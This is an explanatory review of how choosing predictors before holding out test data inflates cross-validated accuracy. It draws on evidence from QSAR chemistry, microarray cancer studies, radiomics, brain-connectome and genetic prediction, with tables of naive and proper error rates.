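Majumdar and Basak's 2018 editorial, *Beware of Naïve q2, use True q2*, distinguishes naive q², calculated by choosing predictors before holding out compounds, from true q², calculated by choosing them afterward. In *On further application of rm2 as a metric for validation*, Mitra, Roy and colleagues (2010) applied the second order to r²m, a stricter relative of q². They proposed this "true" r²m for small data sets, where setting aside a separate test set can leave too few compounds to build a reliable model.

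Baumann and Baumann (2014), in *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, used nested cross-validation to measure the gap between naive and proper errors. The inner loop searches for descriptors and gives a cross-validated error for the winning model. This error is naive because the search has already used every compound in that loop. The outer loop only tests, and gives the proper error. They checked both errors against a large set of compounds used in neither loop.

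Their first data set gave the solubility in water of about 1,300 molecules. They used 300 of these to cut the descriptors to 50, then removed those 300 from the data to prevent bias. From the rest they drew a sample of 60 to represent a small study and held out the other 939 as a check, repeating the draw 400 times. The second data set contained 175 relatives of the malaria drug artemisinin, with 119 descriptors. They used 100 of these compounds for the study and 75 for the check, and repeated the draw 100 times. The table gives the average squared errors.

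| Data | Training compounds | Naive error | Proper error | Error on untouched compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 58 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Solubility | 28 | 0.76 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| Artemisinin | 98 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Artemisinin | 48 | 0.50 | 1.44 | 1.43 |

The proper error was within about 2% of the error on untouched compounds in every row. With the larger training sets, the naive error was a third too low for solubility and almost half too low for artemisinin. When Baumann and Baumann cut the artemisinin training set from 98 compounds to 48, the models became much worse, but the naive error fell from 0.56 to 0.50. A search fits noise more easily in a smaller sample, which lowers the naive error.

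The solubility figures probably understate the effect of the search. Baumann and Baumann compared candidate models in the inner loop by building them on only 40% of the training compounds. Training on fewer compounds makes predictions worse, which raises the naive error, but the naive error was still well below the true error.

We can use these ratios to estimate how much a naive q² might overstate a model's accuracy. Chemists often accept a model if its q² exceeds 0.5. A naive value of 0.5 means that the apparent squared error is half the variance of the outcomes. If the proper error is 1.05/0.70 = 1.5 times as large, as for solubility with 58 training compounds, the true q² is 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25. The ratio for artemisinin gives a true q² of 0.08 with 98 training compounds and −0.44 with 48, which is worse than predicting the average. The ratio varies too much between data sets to serve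 as a correction factor, but a model could clearly pass the 0.5 rule and still predict no better than the average would.

Baumann and Baumann also ran simulations, in which they knew the true relationship and so could calculate each model's exact expected error. In the harder of two designs, they generated 80 cases with 21 correlated predictors, six of which had weak real effects. They repeated this 200 times for each setting. When they combined the search with principal component regression, which merges correlated predictors, the proper estimate was never more than 1.5% from the true error on average.

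The naive error depended on how the search compared candidate models. It was furthest below the true error when the search used leave-one-out, which also let in the most irrelevant predictors. It was still too low when the inner loop held out 40% of its cases at a time, but too high at 80%, because the models had so few cases to learn from. The naive error would match the true error somewhere between 40% and 80%. Baumann and Baumann warn against relying on such a match, because it occurs only where two opposite biases happen to cancel, and that point differs between data sets.

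### Cross-validating or holding compounds back

Chemists disagreed about what to do with an unreliable q². In *Beware of q2!*, Golbraikh and Tropsha (2002) disputed the common assumption that a leave-one-out q² above 0.5 proves high predictive ability. They argued that a model has to predict external compounds, which are compounds not used to build it. In *Assessing Model Fit by Cross-Validation*, Hawkins, Basak and Mills (2003) argued that holding back compounds for testing is wasteful when there are only dozens or scores of them, rather than hundreds. They recommended cross-validation instead, provided researchers do it properly. *Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) modeling of juvenile hormone activity* (Kraker, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007), a study of compounds that mimic an insect hormone, again stressed testing predictive ability at the correct point in the procedure.

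Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides meant different kinds of q². Golbraikh and Tropsha's search picked descriptors for their high leave-one-out q², so the winning model's q² was naive. When Baumann and Baumann applied the same search algorithm to the artemisinin compounds, the naive error estimate was 0.56, but the real error was 1.02. Golbraikh and Tropsha were therefore right to distrust that kind of score. But Hawkins and colleagues were defending cross-validation that repeats the search, which gave an estimate of 1.03 in the same experiment.

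However, a low external score does not always mean that selection leaked. *On Two Novel Parameters for Validation of Predictive QSAR Models* describes how Roy and his co-authors split 119 compounds in 50 ways, each with 89 for training and 30 for testing. A genetic algorithm, which combines pairs of good models to find better ones, chose the descriptors. The model with the highest q², 0.701, scored only 0.240 on its test compounds. Leakage probably contributed, but the split may have too. If the compounds that are hardest to predict happen to land in the test set, the training compounds are easier, so q² rises and the external score falls.

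Kubinyi gives an example in which the split changes the scores of a fixed model. The model predicts how strongly 31 steroids bind to a blood protein from a single descriptor, the presence of a particular double bond. With compounds 1 to 21 for training and the rest for testing, q² was 0.73 and the external score was 0.48. With compounds 13 to 22 for testing and the rest for training, q² was 0.45 and the external score was 0.91. Compound 31, an outlier, was in the test set the first time and in the training set the second.

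Majumdar and Basak (2018), in *Beware of external validation!*, compared validation methods on 300 simulated data sets and the 95 amines, using the lasso to select descriptors. External scores varied so much between random splits that they advised against relying on them, and leave-one-out performed best overall. Later results from Basak and colleagues show that this variation depends heavily on the size of the data set. Over 100 random splits of the 95 amines, their most accurate method had an average squared error of 14.8, with a standard deviation of 5.8. For the 508 compounds, the best method had an average AUC of 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.035. A chemist who split 95 compounds only once could therefore report an error far above or below the average.

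Holding out a single test set still has some advantages. Baumann and Baumann, who prefer nested cross-validation, concede that it clearly separates building a model from testing it. It also tests one finished model, whereas cross-validation tests the procedure that produces models. Some chemists suspect that nested cross-validation is a form of cheating, because each compound helps to build some models and to test others. Baumann and Baumann recall that when the statistician M. Stone proposed an early version in 1974, a commentator compared him to Uri Geller, the entertainer known for bending spoons. Their results count against this suspicion, since the error from nested cross-validation matched the error on compounds that had been used for neither building nor testing those models.

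Cross-validation cannot show how well a model will perform on a new kind of compound. Basak and colleagues, who call it wasteful to split small data sets, claim only that a high cross-validated score predicts accuracy for compounds "of the same chemical type". Holding out a random tenth or quarter of the same collection has the same limitation, because the held-out compounds are of the same types as the rest. To test a model on new kinds of compound, a chemist needs compounds from a different chemical series or a later date.

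### Recent guidance

Benchmarks from 2026 focus on this second problem. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) compares four ways of setting test compounds aside. A random split chooses them by chance, a scaffold split keeps molecules with the same core structure together, a max–min split makes the test set as dissimilar as possible, and a time split reserves the newest compounds. The benchmark uses five-fold cross-validation for the random and scaffold splits, but not for the other two, because their design fixes the test set. For tuning, it recommends validation compounds that resemble the training data, because an unusual validation set can bias the choice of model.

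*Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026) also keeps groups of similar molecules in the same fold. It applies the proper order to more than descriptors, by not allowing held-out molecules to be used to formulate structure–activity rules, tune their thresholds or fit a model. However, one of its analyses compares the best model from each family without a separate validation set. If "best" means best on the held-out molecules, families with more models have more chances to score well by luck.

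*A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites advice from Ash and co-authors on comparing methods with data sets of 500 to 100,000 molecules. They recommend repeating five-fold cross-validation five times, with the same splits for every method, and testing whether the differences between methods are statistically significant. They argue that a single average score depends too much on which compounds land in the test set. This advice would apply to the 508 compounds, but the Selwood data and the amines are too small for it.

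Small studies still differ in how they choose descriptors. *Condition-Specific LC Retention Time Prediction*, which predicts how long compounds take to pass through a chromatography column, follows the proper order by selecting descriptors inside each outer training set. It runs 100 outer tests for each data set and method. *Pharmacophore modeling, 2D-QSAR, drug likeness and toxicity prediction* uses a genetic algorithm to select descriptors for 63 compounds, 46 for training and 17 for testing, and requires a leave-one-out q² above 0.5. If its software calculated that q² after the selection, as is usual, the threshold offers little protection with so few compounds. The 17 test compounds are a fairer check, but by the formula above, their mean squared error has a relative standard deviation of about 34%.

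## How much did it matter in gene-expression studies?

With microarray data, choosing genes before holding out tissue samples made error rates look about 5 percentage points too low for leukaemia and about 9 points too low for colon tumours. For most models of breast cancer outcome, the gap was 12 to 26 points. Researchers measured these gaps by comparing the error rates from choosing genes before and after holding out test data, using the same samples.

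### Diagnosing cancer from two or three genes

In 2001 and 2002, several teams reported that a few genes could classify tumours almost perfectly. Xiong and co-authors applied Fisher's discriminant to three genes and got an error rate of zero on a well-known set of leukaemia samples. They tested the rule on held-out samples, averaging over 200 random splits, but they had chosen the three genes using every sample. Another team got a leave-one-out error of zero on the leukaemia data with two genes, which they had also chosen before holding out any samples.

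Ambroise and McLachlan compared selecting genes before and after holding out test data, using two public data sets. The colon data cover 2,000 genes in 62 samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue. The leukaemia data cover 7,129 genes in 72 samples, 47 from patients with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia and 25 from those with acute myeloid leukaemia.

One of their methods, forward selection, starts with no genes and adds them one by one, each time choosing the gene that gives Fisher's rule the lowest leave-one-out error. To save computing time, they first cut each data set to 400 genes, which added a small bias that they ignored. Selecting three genes this way means comparing 400 + 399 + 398 = 1,197 rules on the same samples. The selected three-gene rule for the colon data had a naive error of 6.5%, or four samples out of 62. When they repeated the selection inside each of ten folds,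 the error was about 15% for rules with more than seven genes, or roughly nine samples. For leukaemia, the naive error was zero with three genes and the proper error was about 5%.

These comparisons are between a leave-one-out error and a ten-fold error, so the order of selection is not the only difference. Ambroise and McLachlan also ran a split-sample test, this time with backward selection, in which a support vector machine starts with all the genes and repeatedly drops those with the smallest weights. They randomly divided the colon samples into two halves of 31, each with 20 tumours and 11 normal samples. They used one half to select genes and calculate the cross-validated errors, and the other only to test the result. Averaged over 50 splits, the error on the untouched half was at least 17.5% however many genes they kept. Proper ten-fold cross-validation came close to the error on the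 untouched half for both data sets. The naive error for leukaemia was about 5 percentage points too low.

The bias was smaller when Ambroise and McLachlan trained on all the samples. They estimated it at 10 to 15 points for the colon data and 2 to 3 points for leukaemia. Selection barely improved accuracy. The properly estimated error stayed almost constant as the support vector machine dropped genes, then rose sharply once fewer than about 64 were left. A laboratory could therefore measure far fewer genes without losing accuracy, but the very short lists that looked good when genes were selected before holding out test data performed worse.

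Other researchers had questioned the labels of six samples in the colon data, three recorded as tumours and three as normal. When Ambroise and McLachlan removed these six, the estimated selection bias fell almost to zero. They cautioned that this was partly to be expected, since nearly any rule will do well once the hard cases are gone. If all six labels are wrong, a perfect rule would still appear to misclassify 10% of the samples, so an error of 15% is better than it looks. Naive selection can also favour genes that happen to agree with the wrong labels.

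Besides ten-fold cross-validation, Ambroise and McLachlan recommended a version of the bootstrap. It draws as many samples as the data set contains, with replacement, so that about 63.2% of the samples appear at least once. The researcher selects genes and builds the rule on these, then tests it on the samples that the draw missed. The average error over many draws, B1, is somewhat too high because each rule has seen fewer distinct samples. The ".632" estimate compensates by mixing in the training error:

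estimate = 0.368 × training error + 0.632 × B1

With thousands of genes, however, the training error is usually zero, so if the labels are random and B1 is 50%, this estimate is only 31.6%. The ".632+" version replaces the weight 0.632 with 0.632/(1 − 0.368r), where r measures overfitting from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and gives the remaining weight to the training error. With random labels, r is 1, so B1 gets all the weight and the estimate rises to 50%. On the colon data, this version was more biased than ten-fold cross-validation, but its typical error was slightly smaller because it varied less.

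### Predicting the outcome of breast cancer

The gap was wider in a study by van 't Veer and co-authors, who tried to predict which breast cancers would spread. Of their 78 patients, 34 developed metastases within five years and 44 did not. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) compares the study's two error rates for the 44 patients who stayed free of disease. The study misclassified 12 of them (27%) with the naive order and 18 (41%) with the proper order. It reported both rates, but the one from the proper order appeared only in supplementary results on a website, and the naive one got more attention.

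McLachlan and colleagues' eight-gene model used the same 78 tumours. *On selection biases with prediction rules formed from gene expression data* (Zhu, McLachlan and colleagues, 2008) gives the ten-fold cross-validation errors for other numbers of genes, again using backward selection with a support vector machine.

| Genes kept | Naive error | Proper error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 40% |
| 8 | 15% | 29% |
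| 32 | 12% | 38% |
| 64 | 10% | 33% |
| 512 | 15% | 31% |
| 5,422 (all) | 37% | 37% |

Predicting a good outcome for every patient would give an error of 44%, so the proper figures show modest predictive ability. The naive figures make the test look useful and make 64 genes look like the best choice. Selecting genes before or after holding out test data gives the same error only when the model keeps every gene.

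Selection can also leak through a published shortlist. Van 't Veer and co-authors had picked 70 genes whose expression tracked the outcome in the 78 patients. When Zhu and colleagues started from those 70 genes and repeated all further selection inside each fold, the error with 32 genes was 19%. Selection still leaked, because the 70 had been chosen using data from every patient who was later held out. When Zhu and colleagues also repeated the choice of 70 in each fold, the error rose to 35%.

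A reader cannot make this correction when a study releases data only for its shortlist. A larger follow-up study of 295 tumours at first released data for only the 70 genes. After data for all 24,481 genes became available, Zhu and colleagues found that the lowest error rose from about 8% to about 14%. The gap may be smaller here because only 61 of the 295 patients had been in the original study. These error rates also have a deeper flaw that reordering cannot fix, because the follow-up study had sorted its tumours into good and poor prognosis mostly by their gene signatures. The models were therefore partly predicting the signature itself.

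Results from other cancers suggest that outcome is generally much harder to predict than diagnosis. Su, Hong and colleagues (2008), in *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, split each of nine public data sets at random 50 times. Each time, they avoided selection leakage by choosing 50 genes using only two-thirds of the samples and testing on the rest. Genes ranked by a t-test distinguished tumours from other tissue with 95% accuracy in liver cancer and 98% in prostate cancer. In the other seven data sets, where the task was to predict survival, relapse or cure, accuracy ranged from 48% to 78%.

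Even the 78% is unimpressive, because predicting "no event" for everyone would be right 86% of the time: only 32 of the 233 leukaemia patients in that data set had the event. Only two of the seven outcome models were more accurate than always guessing the same outcome. Most of the models did carry some information, because their predictions correlated weakly with the true outcomes, but a weak signal leaves a lot of room for leakage to raise the score.

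### Data with nothing to find

A model's true error rate on real tissue is unknown, so researchers have also used data where it must be 50% to compare choosing genes before and after holding out test samples. *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data* (Simon, Radmacher and colleagues, 2003) warned about misuse of the technology, and Simon describes the simulation that he and his co-authors ran. They generated 20 expression profiles of 6,000 genes each from a single distribution and arbitrarily assigned ten to each class. They estimated the error in three ways and repeated the process on many simulated data sets.

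| Method | Result over the simulated data sets |
|---|---|
| Test on the training samples | No errors in 98.2% of data sets |
| Choose genes, then cross-validate (naive) | No errors in 90.2% of data sets |
| Choose genes inside each round (proper) | Median of 11 errors out of 20 |

Cross-validating after selection was therefore barely better than not cross-validating at all. The proper order gave the right answer on average, but its results ranged from 0 to 20 errors. The range was this wide because the 20 leave-one-out models share nearly all their training samples and so tend to be right or wrong together. A study with 20 patients could follow the proper order and still report a perfect score by luck, which 20 independent guesses would achieve only about once in a million tries.

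Independent random numbers lack the correlations found among real genes. Ambroise and McLachlan kept these correlations by shuffling the labels of the real colon samples 20 times and repeating the backward selection each time. The naive error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. The proper error was between 40% and 45%, as expected for these data, since guessing "tumour" and "normal" in their true proportions gives an error of 46% and always guessing "tumour" gives 35%.

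When genes are selected before test samples are held out, randomised labels can give error estimates similar to those from real labels. *Entropy-based gene ranking without selection bias* plots the leave-one-out error for the same colon data after ranking the genes on all the samples. Eight genes gave perfect classification with the real labels, and the error estimates with randomised labels were similar. On random synthetic data, 20 features were enough for a perfect score.

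Zhang and colleagues had seen the same inflation in their random-label simulation. The order also mattered when they compared their own selection method with an older one, recursive feature elimination. The original version of the older method ranked genes once using all the samples, so its published error rates were too low to serve as a benchmark. They had to write a new version that ranked the genes inside each fold.

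### Reporting the best of many classifiers

Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured how far the reported error falls when researchers select genes properly but publish only the best of many classifiers. They built 124 variants of ten standard classification methods by changing the number of genes, the statistic used to rank the genes and the methods' settings. They then ran every variant with five-fold cross-validation on 20 label-shuffled copies of each of two datasets, the colon data and a set of 102 prostate samples.

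| Median error on shuffled labels | Colon | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| All variants and shuffles | 43% | 52% |
| Best of 16 variants (one way of choosing genes) | 34% | 46% |
| Best of all 124 variants | 31% | 41% |

Reporting only the best variant lowered the apparent error by 11 or 12 points. Most of the drop on the colon data came from choosing among the ten methods and a few of their settings. Also varying the number of genes and the ranking statistic increased the number of variants almost eightfold but lowered the error by only 3 more points. Many of these variants differ only slightly and make similar mistakes.

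This bias is much smaller than the one from naive gene selection on shuffled colon labels, which brought the error close to zero. But it could still mislead a reader, since an error of 31% is lower than the 35% from calling every colon sample a tumour.

With the real labels, the best of the 124 variants had an error of about 12% to 13% on the colon data, whether Boulesteix and Strobl used 60% of the samples or 95%. Using fewer samples raised each variant's error, as expected, but it also made the estimates more scattered, which lowered the minimum by about the same amount. A researcher who saw only the best result would wrongly conclude that the extra samples had made no difference.

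Picking a winner can inflate the score much more when each candidate is a single gene. Zhu and colleagues simulated two classes whose averages differed by one standard deviation on every gene. A rule based on any one of these genes has a true error of at least 31%. They trained a one-gene rule for each gene on 20 cases and kept the rule with the lowest error on the test cases. The winner's test error averaged 10% with 50 genes and 4% with 500. Every gene was informative, so the inflation did not depend on having uninformative genes among the candidates.

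### How common the mistake was

Simulations show how much leakage can raise a score, but not how often it occurs in practice. Dupuy and Simon looked for it in published work in *Critical Review of Published Microarray Studies for Cancer Outcome* (2007). They found 90 studies that related gene expression to relapse, death or response to treatment, and examined in detail the 42 published in 2004. Half of those 42 had at least one of three basic flaws.

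- **Finding genes:** 9 of 23 studies did not adequately control, or did not clearly explain how they controlled, the number of genes that would pass a significance test by chance.
- **Grouping patients:** 13 of 28 studies chose genes that tracked the outcome, clustered the patients on those genes, and then presented the match between clusters and outcome as a discovery.
- **Predicting outcomes:** 12 of 28 studies used a form of cross-validation that gave a biased estimate of accuracy.

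The clustering flaw is a form of selection leakage that involves no classifier. Dupuy and Simon demonstrated it with 50 simulated patients and 10,000 random genes. By chance, about 500 of those genes should differ between responders and non-responders at the 5% significance level. Clustering the patients on such genes separated most responders from most non-responders, but clustering on all the genes did not.

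Of the 13 prediction studies that relied on cross-validation, 12 had used the outcomes of the test samples before validation, most often to select genes. None of the 15 studies with a separate test set had done so. Keeping a separate test set seems to have made the mistake much easier to avoid, but these sets were small, with a median of 25 samples. If a classifier's true accuracy is 70%, its measured accuracy on 25 samples has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

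Dupuy and Simon recorded what researchers did but could not measure how much each of the 12 accuracies was inflated. That requires the classifier's true accuracy, which is known in a simulation but not in a published study. Simulations on pure noise tend to overstate the typical effect, because real tumours usually differ in at least some genes. Ambroise and McLachlan reanalysed real data both ways, selecting genes before and after holding out test data. This gives the most direct estimate of the effect in practice, but only a few data sets have been reanalysed.

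It is unclear how quickly practice improved. Boulesteix and Strobl wrote in 2009 that most recent studies selected genes properly, and therefore left improper selection out of their own experiment. Three years later, Sung and colleagues described the literature as "rife with" papers that had made the mistake. These accounts could both be right, since neither paper gives a count and older studies remain in the literature after practice changes.

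Testing on new patients is more demanding, and few classifiers have been tested that way more than once. Castaldi, Dahabreh and Ioannidis (2011), in *An empirical assessment of validation practices for molecular classifiers*, took a sample of published classifiers, reviewed all 758 studies that cited the original papers, and found only one further independent validation. They concluded that many of the cross-validation practices in use were potentially biased, and called for routine testing on outside data, preferably in much larger studies.

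As in chemistry, though, a drop in accuracy on outside data does not by itself show that selection leaked. Qin, Huang and Begg show in *Cautionary note on using cross-validation for molecular classification* that cross-validation can also mislead when a laboratory processes specimens in systematically different ways. If it runs all the tumours one week and all the normal samples the next, any gene whose reading drifts between the two weeks will predict the diagnosis in every fold, even when genes are selected after the test fold is held out, and will fail at another hospital. The gap between cross-validated and independent accuracy therefore reflects the combined effect of leakage, processing differences and differences between patients. Only rerunning the analysis on the original data, with selection after holding out, can isolate the part due to leakage.

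The chosen genes can still be useful even when selection leakage has affected their validation score. The 70 genes from the breast cancer study became the basis of MammaPrint, a prognostic test that the US Food and Drug Administration approved. Sung and colleagues count it among the field's few clear successes because it later predicted outcomes in independent groups of patients.

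## When is the inflation large, and when is it negligible?

Choosing predictors before holding out test cases makes almost no difference when a study has dozens of cases per predictor, but it can make a nearly useless model look good when there are several predictors per case. In experiments that tried both orders on the same data, choosing predictors first raised AUC by an average of 0.001 on ordinary benchmark data, but the rise reached 0.15 on some small collections of tumour scans. The rise also depends on how strongly the predictors are really related to the outcome.

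### Ordinary data sets

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 2,047 public data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. The median number of cases was 1,901 and the median number of predictors was 18. For each leak, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation twice with the same folds and random seed, once properly and once with a single faulty step. The difference between the two AUCs measures the effect of that step, because everything else stays the same.

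| Leak | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the predictors using all the data | 0.000 |
| Compressing the predictors into a few combinations using all the data | 0.001 |
| Choosing predictors on all the data, ordinary data sets | 0.001 |
| Choosing predictors on all the data, more than one predictor per ten cases | 0.018 |
| Using the test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Replacing each category with its average outcome over all the data | 0.021 |
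| Copying test cases into the training data (10% duplication) | 0.013 to 0.026 |
| Reporting the best of 10 model configurations on the test data | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of 10 random seeds | 0.045 |

Rescaling on all the data raised the AUC by only 0.005 even with 50 cases, although manuals tell users to split the data before any preprocessing. A chain of three preprocessing leaks lowered the AUC by 0.007. Choosing predictors on all the data was also harmless on average in 72 ordinary data sets. It mattered in the 49 data sets with more than one predictor per ten cases, and added up to 0.10 where there were about as many predictors as cases. When Roth combined four of the leaks, the total rise was smaller than the sum of the separate rises in 92% of data sets.

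The two largest figures in the table come from choosing among finished models, and both are uncertain. Roth compared the best of ten configurations with one picked at random, so part of the 0.040 is a real advantage of the better model. With only one configuration there is nothing to choose, yet the "leaky" AUC was still 0.021 lower than the clean one. Roth suggests noise, but the average difference over 2,047 data sets is about 25 standard errors from zero, so the two procedures must differ in some other way. In a second experiment, the effect of choosing among seeds depended on the type of model. Picking the best of ten seeds added 0.016 for random forests, which average many randomised decision trees, and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed.

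Roth also drew subsamples of different sizes from the larger data sets. The best of ten configurations gained 0.115 with 50 cases, 0.053 with 2,000 and 0.039 with 10,000. The best of ten seeds gained 0.137, 0.059 and 0.005 at the same sizes. Roth treats the gain from seeds as pure luck, and infers that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain from choosing a configuration at around 2,000 cases but only 10% at 10,000. That split is rough, because the gain from seeds fell from 0.059 at 2,000 cases to 0.007 at 5,000, and it would have fallen only to 0.037 if luck shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Roth switched from 239 data sets to 152 larger ones between those two sizes, which may explain part of the drop.

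Roth nevertheless concludes that no data set is large enough to be safe, partly because the gain from choosing a configuration was unrelated to size across whole data sets (a correlation of −0.04). The subsamples are better evidence of the effect of size because they change only the number of cases, while large and small benchmark data sets also differ in their predictors and difficulty.

Even a score without selection leakage is less certain than researchers usually report. Roth calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from the five folds. Only 55% of them contained the AUC measured on a separate half of the data, because the folds share most of their training cases and their scores therefore vary too little.

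### Several predictors for every case

The ratio of features to patients is much less favourable in radiomics, where researchers calculate hundreds or thousands of features, such as texture and shape, from scans of perhaps 200 patients. In *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, Demircioğlu (2021) chose features from ten public radiomics data sets both before ten-fold cross-validation and inside each fold, then compared the best AUC from each approach. The experiment combined seven selection methods with seven classifiers and kept between 1 and 32 features.

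The last column of the table divides the rise in AUC by the largest rise possible, since an AUC cannot exceed 1.

| Tumour and scan | Cases | Features | Features per case | Proper AUC | Naive AUC | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, MRI | 100 | 7,105 | 71 | 0.854 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Brain, MRI | 51 | 396 | 7.8 | 0.865 | 0.972 | 79% |
| Lung, CT | 183 | 1,004 | 5.5 | 0.621 | 0.770 | 39% |
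| Head and neck, CT | 273 | 1,322 | 4.8 | 0.678 | 0.765 | 27% |
| Lung, CT | 211 | 1,004 | 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.855 | 47% |
| Lung, CT | 293 | 1,004 | 3.4 | 0.636 | 0.765 | 35% |
| Lung, CT | 91 | 242 | 2.7 | 0.811 | 0.872 | 32% |
| Thyroid, ultrasound | 768 | 940 | 1.2 | 0.631 | 0.698 | 18% |
| Prostate, MRI | 260 | 264 | 1.0 | 0.965 | 0.985 | 57% |
| Lung, PET | 262 | 117 | 0.4 | 0.646 | 0.687 | 12% |

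The naive AUC was higher in all ten data sets, although the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest lung CT set or for the PET set. The rise was larger where there were fewer cases per feature, with a correlation of −0.72. AUC cannot exceed 1, which hides some of this pattern. The first prostate set's AUC rose by 0.146, less than that of one of the lung sets, but only because it could rise no further. When each rise is measured as a share of the possible rise, the order of the data sets follows the number of features per case fairly closely. The main exception is the second prostate set, which started so close to 1 that a rise of 0.02 was more than half of the possible rise.

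Even when the naive order raises AUC only slightly, it can hide many misclassifications. In the first prostate set, it raised the AUC of one combination of selection method and classifier by only 0.07. At the chosen threshold, that combination misclassified 16 of the 100 patients in the naive order and 33 in the proper order.

The selection method does not reliably indicate how large the inflation will be. In Demircioğlu's experiment, backward selection with a support vector machine showed the least bias on average, but in simulations by Vabalas and colleagues, the same kind of method showed more bias than simple ranking.

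The formula for null predictors given earlier explains why the ratio of predictors to cases matters so much. Suppose the researcher keeps the best tenth of the candidates. Then m, the average of n r² among those kept, is about 4.4 regardless of the sample size, and k/n is a tenth of the number of predictors per case. Converted from accuracy to AUC, the formula becomes

naive AUC ≈ Φ(√2 × √(k/n) × (m − 1)/√m),

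so the inflation depends only on the ratio. For null predictors it is 0.03 with one predictor per hundred cases, 0.09 with one per ten, 0.27 with one per case and 0.45 with five per case. Vabalas and colleagues found the same direction in simulations, in which naive accuracy on random data rose as they increased the ratio from one feature for every three cases to 20 features per case.

The real data follow this order, but the rises are much smaller than the formula predicts. Roth's average of 0.018 came from data sets where the formula predicts at least 0.09, and the radiomics sets with about five features per case gained 0.09 to 0.15 where it predicts 0.45. Smaller rises would be expected if many features overlap and some carry real information. The formula is therefore more useful for warning of inflation than for correcting scores. The ratio of candidates to cases also does not fully determine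 the inflation. If a researcher always keeps ten predictors, adding cases reduces the inflation even when the number of candidates grows in proportion.

### Weak signals and strong ones

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, held the predictors constant and varied the outcome. Their predictors were 35,778 connections, one for each pair of 268 brain regions, measuring how closely the two regions' activity rises and falls together in brain scans. They kept the 5% of connections that best tracked an outcome, fitted a ridge regression, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual values. In a sample of 424 to 605 young people, choosing the connections before cross-validation changed the results as follows.

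| Outcome | Proper correlation | Naive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Score on a reasoning test | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 |

Brain connections do not predict attention problems when they are selected after the test data are held out (q² = −0.13). Selecting them beforehand inflates the score so much that they appear to predict attention problems as well as they predict reasoning. The score for predicting age rose only slightly, as expected for a strong signal.

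The connections have almost no real ability to predict attention problems, so this result can be compared with the theory for null predictors. If all 35,778 connections were independent, the same reasoning as for the simple classifier would give a naive correlation of about 0.96 with 500 participants. The observed correlation was 0.48, which is what selecting about 40 of 800 independent connections would give. Connections that share a region overlap heavily, but there was still enough independent variation for selection to produce a moderate spurious correlation.

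Sample size mattered here as well. Rosenblatt and colleagues repeated the experiment in three other data sets, and the inflation was smallest in the largest one, which had about 7,900 children. When they drew only 400 children at a time from that data set, the naive order added between 0.17 and 0.67 to the correlation for reasoning. With thousands of participants, each fold selects nearly the same connections, so a single held-out child has little influence on the list.

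The ratio of predictors to samples is even more extreme in genetic prediction. In *Application of high-dimensional feature selection*, Bermingham, Pong-Wong and colleagues (2015) predicted height, HDL cholesterol and body mass index for 2,186 Croatians from 263,357 genetic markers, about 120 times as many markers as people. The theoretically expected correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.44 for height, 0.33 for cholesterol and 0.29 for body mass index. Models that used every marker reached only about 0.25, 0.19 and 0.12. When the researchers ranked the markers using data from all the Croatians before cross-validation, the correlations rose to as much as twice the theoretical values. Enlarging the test set from 1.25% to 10% of the sample made no substantial difference, because each test person has the same influence on the ranking either way.

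Bermingham and colleagues also reported a much larger effect in a separate group of 810 people from Orkney, where the correlations were up to seven, eight and nine times the theoretical values of 0.13, 0.10 and 0.09, or about 0.9 for height and 0.8 for the other two traits. Ordinary selection leakage cannot explain this, because they say they chose the markers from Croatian data alone. Genuine accuracy cannot explain it either, because they estimated that genes account for about 30% of the variation in body mass, so even a perfect genetic prediction would have a correlation of only √0.3, or 0.55, with measured body mass. Either Orkney data entered the selection or training in some way, or the figures contain another error. The twofold rise among the Croatians is therefore the safer measure of the effect of selection leakage.

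### How many studies are affected

Various kinds of leakage are common in published work. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* says the total is probably "a vast underestimate", because reviewers who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the studies they sample.

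The total covers many mistakes besides choosing predictors too early, such as having no test set or putting the same patient in both the training and test data. The list draws on 41 reviews, nine of which mention selecting features on the test data. Two of those nine list only this mistake and count the affected papers. The problem appeared in 23 of 41 genomics papers in one review and 48 of 71 clinical epidemiology papers in the other. These rates may not be typical, since people tend to review fields where they already suspect a problem. The list also doesn't measure how much each paper's score was inflated, and Roth's results suggest that in many cases the inflation could be very small.

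In some cases, leakage accounted for all of a model's apparent predictive power. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe a prominent 2017 paper on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. A reanalysis that removed the leakage from feature selection found no predictive power. The journal later retracted the paper, which had 254 citations by then.

Less direct evidence suggests that inflation may be larger in small samples. Vabalas and colleagues reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, with a median of 80 participants. Studies with fewer participants reported higher accuracy (the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70). With proper validation, accuracy should rise with sample size, because a model with more training cases usually predicts better. Leakage would explain the negative correlation, but so would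 publication bias, if small studies with poor results tend to stay unpublished.

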